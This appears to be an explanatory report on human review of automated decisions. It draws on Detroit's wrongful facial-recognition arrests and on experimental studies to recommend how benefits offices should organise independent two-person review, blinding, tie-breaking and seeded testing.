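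The police did show a set of photographs to another person, a security contractor who worked for the shop, and she picked out Williams. But she had seen the thief only on the security video. She was therefore doing roughly the same job as a second examiner, without the training, and her answer added little to the software's result. Anyone who read the file quickly would have taken it for an eyewitness identification.

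Detroit settled the lawsuit in 2024 without admitting liability. Under the settlement, police may show a line-up only to someone who saw the suspect in person.

Another part of the settlement would help a second examiner. Reports of a possible match must describe any flaws in the probe image and any editing. They must also give the date of the matching photograph and the number of other photographs of the same person in the database. If the database held six pictures of a man and the software ranked only the oldest one highly, that would be a good reason to doubt the match. An examiner who saw only the two most similar pictures wouldn't know that the other five had ranked lower.

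### Porcha Woodruff

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. Facial recognition software had matched her photograph with an image from a surveillance camera.

The 2019 directive was in force when Woodruff was arrested. BridgeDetroit describes it as requiring police analysts to verify any match and a supervisor to approve it, so at least two people had to be involved, but not necessarily two examiners. Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition Policy* (2023), which took effect six months after her arrest, explicitly required at least two examiners and a supervisor. It is unclear who checked Woodruff's match, or whether they knew what the first analyst had decided. Her case shows that the safeguards as a whole failed, but not which of the people responsible for the match made the mistake.

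The later investigation is better documented. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that witnesses had not described the carjacker as pregnant. The lead detective knew this and, according to the department, didn't go back to ask them about it. A second examiner who saw only two photographs of a face could not have noticed this discrepancy.

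This complicates the argument for keeping examiners ignorant of the case. Someone who compares faces shouldn't know that the candidate has a record for carjacking, because that could influence the comparison. But somebody has to know that the candidate is heavily pregnant and the carjacker apparently wasn't. The sensible solution is to give these tasks to different people and let the detective who knows the facts reject a match that the face examiners have approved.

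Others besides Williams and Woodruff have sued. The ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, lists six lawsuits over facial recognition, with case numbers from 2020 to 2024. Three are from Detroit, and the others are from New Jersey, Georgia and Texas. The detective whom Williams sued is also the defendant in one of the other Detroit cases. People can sue whether or not a second examiner approved the match, so these cases can't be used to calculate how often dual review fails.

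### Why a line-up can repeat the mistake

In a photo line-up, a witness looks at pictures of a suspect and several "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, this is normally new evidence, because the witness's memory is independent of whatever made the police suspect that person.

A facial recognition search undermines this independence. Detroit's rules call for at least five fillers, who should fit the witness's description in age, height, sex, race and general appearance. But the software chose the suspect by comparing faces with a picture of the offender, so an innocent lookalike may resemble the offender far more than any filler does. With five fillers, a witness who guessed at random would pick the lookalike one time in six, but a witness who remembered the offender well might do so much more often.

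The carjacking victim in Woodruff's case saw a line-up that included the photograph the software had matched. Detroit's police chief said this violated department policy and compared it to putting a suspect's twin in the line-up.

The 2024 rules forbid police to use an image from a facial recognition search in a photo line-up. That alone would not be enough, because a different photograph of the same lookalike would have much the same effect. The more useful rule requires a supervisor to make sure, before a line-up, that there is independent, reliable evidence besides the match that the suspect committed the crime. If police can't find any, they can't show the witness a photograph of the lookalike.

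The officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is the suspect, and must show them one at a time. The police also must not tell the witness that they used facial recognition. These precautions keep an officer from hinting at the answer, but the witness could still pick an innocent person who looks like the offender.

Detroit police can't arrest a suspect based only on a facial recognition match and a witness picking the suspect from a line-up. They need further evidence, such as DNA or phone location data, and two commanding officers must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing. These officers review the evidence for the arrest and don't need to repeat the examiners' comparison of the faces. If phone data placed the suspect in another city, the officers could stop the arrest even if every examiner had wrongly confirmed the match.

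### What the new rules have achieved in Detroit

Detroit police used facial recognition nine times in 2025, down 91 percent from 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. That implies about 100 searches in 2023. The article attributes the drop partly to the lawsuits and the settlement. Fewer searches put fewer innocent people at risk, even if the second examiner's check is ineffective. With only nine searches, a year without a wrongful arrest would be very weak evidence that the checks work.

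The settlement requires the department to audit earlier cases, back to 2017, in which a match led to an arrest or a warrant. The auditors must find out whether police used a line-up and whether they had independent evidence. If they didn't, the department must inform the prosecutor. The audit could identify other people in Williams's position, but it doesn't have to establish whether a second examiner checked each match or saw the first examiner's answer.

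The department also reports to a civilian board every week on how many searches it ran, which crimes they concerned and how many produced a lead. It doesn't have to report how often a second examiner rejected a match the first had accepted. A search where that happened would appear in the same column as one where the first examiner found no match.

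## How should two-person review be organised?

When a decision would go against someone, two trained people should judge the facts separately. Each should write down an answer before seeing the system's score or the other reviewer's answer, and each should be able to stop the decision. If they disagree, the office should take no action against the person until someone has established the facts. Researchers have tested several of these steps individually, but apparently not the whole arrangement.

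### Which decisions need a second reviewer?

An office should use two reviewers for adverse decisions, meaning those that refuse, reduce or take away something, and one for the rest. The main reason is to save staff time. Suppose Petra Lang's benefits office makes 50,000 decisions a year with its software, and each review takes six minutes. One reviewer for every decision takes 5,000 hours a year, and two take 10,000. If 20 percent of the decisions are adverse and only those get a second review, the total is 6,000 hours. The office would then need about four full-time officials for reviews instead of six or seven.

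The office has to define an "adverse" decision by its effect on the person. A low risk score in a domestic violence case can leave a victim without protection, even though it may sound favourable. In such cases, a second reviewer should be able to escalate the case without the first reviewer's agreement. If a reviewer turns the software's favourable recommendation into a refusal, that decision needs a second reviewer too.

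A second reviewer can't catch mistakes in files they never see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reviewers see, as well as on how competent they are. Its evidence is an exploratory experiment with one model and one task that did not observe any reviewers. If the software in Lang's office sent only its least confident outputs for a second review, her flag, with its score of 87, might never get one.

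Officials should also check a random sample of the favourable decisions, in case the software pays some people too little. The EDPS gives 10 percent as an example rate and wants samples to include different kinds of outcome. Checking 10 percent of the 40,000 favourable decisions would take another 400 hours.

### Who should the two reviewers be?

The two reviewers should have equal rank, and neither should write the other's appraisal. There is little direct evidence about rank, but the risks are fairly obvious. If Hughes were Amin's manager, Amin would have to contradict her boss to protect Lang. If Amin were Hughes's manager, he might skim the file and leave the decision to her. Seniority doesn't guarantee a correct review either. In the Mayfield case, an examiner with 35 years of experience and the head of the unit both confirmed a colleague's mistake.

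The reviewers' ability matters more. Berger and colleagues compared weak, average and strong performers in the two-person procedure described earlier, in which a second person decides when the first disagrees with the AI. Accuracy was 17 percentage points higher when a weak performer went first and a strong one broke the ties than when the weak performer only received the AI's advice. With a weak tie-breaker, it was 1 point lower. These were simulated pairs, and the second person had a different job from Amin's, but the result suggests that an office shouldn't give the second review to whoever is free.

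The second reviewer should come from another team if possible, so that the two are less likely to share misunderstandings. Small offices could exchange files where data protection law allows it. The EDPS also recommends a written list of the skills each role requires, and rotating staff between tasks so that reviewing doesn't become a habit. Changing the pairs regularly would also help, because Amin would have less time to learn that Hughes is usually right. However, new pairs need training, and specialists spend less time on the files they know best.

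### Should reviewers judge before they see the output?

Reviewers should judge a case before seeing the AI's output, but the benefit may disappear if they can revise their answers afterwards. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements about three criminal cases and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also gave a rating, and in the last case its rating contradicted the statements. In that case, 66 percent of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37 percent of those who had already seen it.

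The people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong rating and could confirm or change their own. After that, only 43 percent gave the right answer, compared with 34 percent of the other group when they could see the AI's rating, and the difference was not significant. Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 adopted the AI's answer outright, while 32 settled on "medium".

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. Where the AI was wrong and the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, and people who had seen the AI's rating put it at 28. But with the wrong ratings in view, only about 30 percent of each group were right in all three of the cases where the AI erred. (The two steps used different scales, so the loss of accuracy is harder to measure than in the first experiment.)

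The participants were members of the public, and an official who knows the rules may be less likely to abandon a correct answer. Judging before seeing the AI's rating may also lead to worse judgements when the AI is right. In the first experiment, people who had seen correct ratings made better judgements than people who hadn't, but the larger second experiment found no significant difference.

An office should therefore lock the first answer. If Hughes writes "arrears, no undeclared income" and then sees the 87, he shouldn't be able to change it to "unclear" without anyone noticing. He could add a comment, and if he changed his mind, someone else would look at the file.

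Software can enforce this order. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-evaluation tool that makes reviewers finish their own assessment before it shows them the AI's. The tool then displays both side by side, with the AI's reasons and excerpts from the document, and logs any objections. Comparing the two assessments is a good way to find the AI's errors, but the experiments by Agudo and colleagues suggest a risk that reviewers will reopen a judgement that was right.

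### What if the AI gives a separate opinion instead of advice?

Berger and colleagues think it is a mistake for a person to judge a case after seeing the AI's output. The result then depends on whether the person can tell good advice from bad, which people do poorly. People may also lose their skills if they always have advice to lean on. Their procedure avoids these problems by keeping the human's and the AI's judgements separate. It needed a second person in only 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, so it takes less work than having two people review everything.

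For adverse decisions, an office should keep the separate judgements but change how it combines them. Suppose two reviewers each judge 70 percent of fraud flags correctly without help, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Wrong flags stopped | Right flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 70% | 70% |
| Second reviewer decides if the first rejects the flag | 49% | 91% |
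| Both reviewers must confirm the flag | 91% | 49% |

The middle row shows Berger and colleagues' procedure, in which both reviewers must reject a wrong flag to overturn it (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

The rule that both reviewers must confirm a flag protects Lang far better, but losing half of the correct flags is a serious drawback. Better reviewers would solve this. If each were right 90 percent of the time without help, the rule would stop 99 percent of wrong flags and still confirm 81 percent of correct ones. An office therefore needs to know how well its staff do on their own, and the EDPS recommends testing this periodically.

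### Why is it hard to hide the output?

Hiding the software's output from a reviewer is easy if the case would exist without it. For example, when a woman reports her partner to the police, an officer can assess the danger before any software does. But Hughes has Lang's file only because the software flagged it as suspicious, and he knows this even if the office hides the score.

The office could mix in files that the software hasn't flagged. To make a file equally likely to be flagged or unflagged, it would need one unflagged file for every flagged one. With 10,000 flags a year, that adds 1,000 hours of work for the first reviewers alone. A smaller mix would take less time, but if one file in five is unflagged, Hughes still knows that any given file probably has a flag. Adding unflagged files also means that officials read the private papers of people nobody suspects, but it could reveal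 errors that the software misses.

An easier option is to change the question. The office could give Hughes Lang's documents and ask him what her regular monthly income was in March, rather than whether she committed fraud. He can answer without knowing which payment the software flagged. If his figure matches what she declared, there is no case. This works best when the decision depends on a fact in the documents, and would be less useful for a vague prediction such as "moderate risk".

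With a face match, the output is the candidate's photograph, so a reviewer has to see it to check the match. The office can still hide the match score and the candidate's position on the list. It can also mix in pairs of photographs known to show different people, so that reviewers can't assume every pair is a probable match.

### Should the second reviewer see the first one's verdict?

The office should hide Hughes's verdict from Amin until she has recorded her own, since second checkers in some experiments did less when they could see a reliable partner's results. She should still see any evidence he has gathered. If he phoned Lang's former employer, the file should contain a note of what the employer told him, without his conclusion.

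This has the same difficulty as hiding the software's output. If Amin gets only the files that Hughes has confirmed, she knows his verdict when they arrive. To prevent this, the office has to send her every flagged file, including those he has rejected. The 1,000 hours calculated above already include these files. If Hughes confirmed 60 percent of the flags and she saw only those, her reviews would take 600 hours, so proper blinding adds 400 hours a year.

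Those hours show the office how often he rejects flags that she would have confirmed. They don't directly protect anyone, because his rejection is already enough to stop a flag. An office that can't spare the hours should at least hide his name and reasons.

The two reviews can happen at the same time or one after the other. The EDPS paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), recommends sequential review where there is time to reflect and parallel review for fast, safety-critical work. A benefits office can choose mostly on convenience, provided neither reviewer can see the other's answer.

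### Who resolves a disagreement?

If Hughes and Amin disagree, Lang should keep her payments while a third person looks into the case. The documented tie-breaker that the EDPS recommends should also cover cases where a reviewer disagrees with a high-confidence output from the system.

The third person should look for new evidence, for example by asking Lang about the payment, rather than simply cast a deciding vote. If the new evidence supports the flag, both reviewers can judge the file again. A deciding vote would turn the veto into a majority decision, which let through about 10 wrong matches instead of 4 in the earlier example with Keller and Osman.

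Berger and colleagues recommend using the most skilled people as tie-breakers, because only a minority of cases reach them. If Hughes and Amin disagreed on 15 percent of 10,000 adverse files and each disagreement took 12 minutes to resolve, tie-breaking would take 300 hours. Phone calls and letters could easily double that. The tie-breaker shouldn't be a manager whose bonus depends on how much fraud the office finds, and the software's score shouldn't break the tie either.

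Some offices may prefer to have the reviewers discuss each case. Discussion can lead a group to adopt the AI's answer, so *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a devil's advocate would help. In the experiment, 350 people in 120 groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Members made their own predictions, saw the AI's, discussed the case and then voted.

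In most groups, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate, arguing against either the AI's prediction or the group's majority. In some groups it asked three questions at the start, and in others it joined in throughout. Only the version that argued against the AI's prediction throughout significantly improved accuracy, by about 0.14 standard deviations. The result was barely significant (p = 0.047), and with four versions tested, it could well be due to chance.

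None of the versions significantly reduced reliance on wrong predictions, which matters most for someone like Lang. The improvement also came mainly from the kinds of cases the AI had been trained on. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with fewer earlier offences out of its training data, and the chatbot did not reliably help groups notice the AI's mistakes about these defendants.

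Groups with the persistent chatbot talked longer, and their members rated their own performance and their teammates' contributions lower. These drawbacks may come with real argument. A newer chatbot might argue better, since this one sometimes repeated itself until people ignored it.

Giving the role to a colleague has its own problems. Chiang and colleagues cite research that people are less persuasive when arguing for something they don't believe, and may worry about losing the group's acceptance. If Amin had to defend every claimant, Hughes would soon discount her objections. Both reviewers could instead answer a standard question in writing, such as "What innocent explanation would fit these documents?" Nobody seems to have tested this with two reviewers, but it would be easy to try.

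### What should the office record?

The office should record each reviewer's verdict separately, with the time spent, a short reason and what was on the screen when they decided. A joint record that the file "passed dual review" is nearly useless because it does not show who noticed what.

Separate records also make individual feedback possible. In the chemical plant experiments, people who shared a task but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as carefully as people working alone. Such feedback is probably the best-supported measure against social loafing, and it is inexpensive. But feedback can turn into blame, and an official who fears punishment may choose whichever answer is easiest to defend, which is often the software's.

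The EDPS therefore recommends looking for the root cause of a failure rather than someone to blame. If only Amin overlooks the word "arrears", her manager should show her the payslip, but if six officials overlook it, the office should move the word to the top of the screen.

Reviewers should give a reason for confirming an output as well as for rejecting one. If only rejections require an explanation, a tired official has an incentive to confirm. Writing one sentence might take a minute, which would add about 333 hours if each of 10,000 adverse files is reviewed twice.

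*Beyond accuracy* also recommends recording who has to justify a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. For example, the office could decide in advance that if reviewers reject 20 flags involving holiday pay in one month, it will stop using such flags until someone repairs the software. The EDPS wants reviewers to be able to halt a whole system without fear of reprisals. It also recommends reconsidering the review procedure whenever the software changes, since officials may have learned to look for mistakes that the new version no longer makes.

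### How much time should each case get?

Reviewers should get as much time per case as they need to find mistakes in a trial with known answers. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during reviews, and breaks after high-stakes or distressing decisions. It doesn't suggest numbers, which would vary a lot between tasks. In its 2025 paper, it notes that checking whether a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

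At six minutes a file, Hughes could review 60 files in six hours. Six minutes might be enough to check payslips but not a long medical history. Managers also must not turn the maximum into a target, for example by asking why he reviewed only 45 files today, because that kind of target led Robodebt's staff to approve debt notices without proper checks.

Giving adverse decisions more time may be a better use of money than having a second reviewer check every decision. Reviewing all 50,000 decisions twice, at six minutes per review, takes 10,000 hours. In the same time, the office could give each favourable decision one six-minute review and each adverse decision two 18-minute reviews. Lang's file would then get 36 minutes of review instead of 12. The only people worse off would be those whose favourable decisions contain mistakes that a second reviewer would have caught.

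### Does the second reviewer catch anything?

The most useful measure is the share of the first reviewer's mistakes that the second reviewer catches. To calculate it, the office needs files for which it knows the right answer. It can get these by thoroughly investigating a sample of real files, or by adding **seeded test cases**, whose answers it already knows, to the real ones.

Airports have used seeded test cases for years. Software inserts a recorded X-ray of a gun or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns afterwards whether they caught it. The fake threats give screeners practice at spotting something they almost never see and let the airport measure how well each person does. At many European airports, screeners who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

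In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied an airport where screeners caught 88 percent of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images of bags. When 51 screeners examined 600 of these images, they judged 34 percent to be unrealistic. Some showed a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or a weapon lying where no terrorist would put it. Such images are probably easier to spot, so the 88 percent probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would catch. The detection rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who did better on fake threats also did better in a certification test. The study did not test whether fake threats make people better at finding real ones.

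A benefits office can make realistic test cases from its own past mistakes by changing the names and dates. It must make sure a test case can't stop anyone's payments. The EDPS recommends such tests only where they don't affect real people or disrupt the reviewers' work.

Suppose the office seeds 500 wrong flags a year. First reviewers accept 150 of them, and second reviewers reject 60 of those 150. The second reviewers have then caught 40 percent of the mistakes the first reviewers missed, even if they rejected 70 percent of all 500. With only 150 cases, the true figure could plausibly be between about 32 and 48 percent. The office also needs to seed some correct flags, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score on the wrong ones.

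Reviewing 500 test cases twice, at six minutes per review, takes 100 hours. Adding the time for sampling, written reasons and disagreements brings the total to about 7,100 hours a year, still well below 10,000.

Reviewers may miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors among the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 51 percent of the false positives but only 40 percent of the false negatives. They often recognised a bad rating without changing their own. An office should therefore count what reviewers decide, not the doubts they later report.

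### What does near-total agreement mean?

The EDPS recommends documenting how often reviewers agree, but that figure is hard to interpret on its own, because two reviewers would agree on every file if both were always right or if both confirmed every decision without reading the file.

Very high agreement between ordinary reviewers is suspicious. Two reviewers who are each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, disagree on 18 percent of files. To agree on 99 percent with independent errors, each would have to be right about 99.5 percent of the time. Unless the files are very easy, it is more likely that the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

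Agreement with the software is just as ambiguous. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2 percent of the time. Yet only 18 percent of the prisoners it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. The officials may be deferring blindly, but they may also have been right to accept most of the lower ratings, since the 3.2 percent covers all ratings and the 18 percent covers only the high ones.

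Officials may also have a practical reason to agree with RisCanvi. An official who changes its rating needs a different person to validate the change, and Agudo and colleagues mention no such requirement for confirming a rating. If there is none, only officials who question the software face a second check, and the others can avoid the extra work by agreeing. An office that wants to protect people from wrong ratings should require a second person to validate the decision when an official confirms an adverse rating.

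Review times can help to explain a high agreement rate. If a reviewer confirms a ten-page file in 20 seconds, she hasn't read it. But averages can hide this, since an average of six minutes might mean one minute for half of the files and eleven for the rest. Long reviews don't prove much, because people can look at a document without taking it in.

All this measurement is expensive for a small office. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares it with using a checklist. An auditor can quickly confirm that staff have had training and that a stop button exists, but not that anyone would notice a wrong output. Testing reviewers directly can show whether they would, but it takes expertise in psychology or user research, and the results may not apply to another office. The paper suggests combining the two, using tests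 where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

Dual review is worth testing, because a checklist can show only that two people took part. If second reviewers in Lang's office caught just 5 percent of the seeded mistakes that first reviewers had accepted, the office should change the procedure or use those 1,000 hours for something else, such as longer first reviews or fixing the software.
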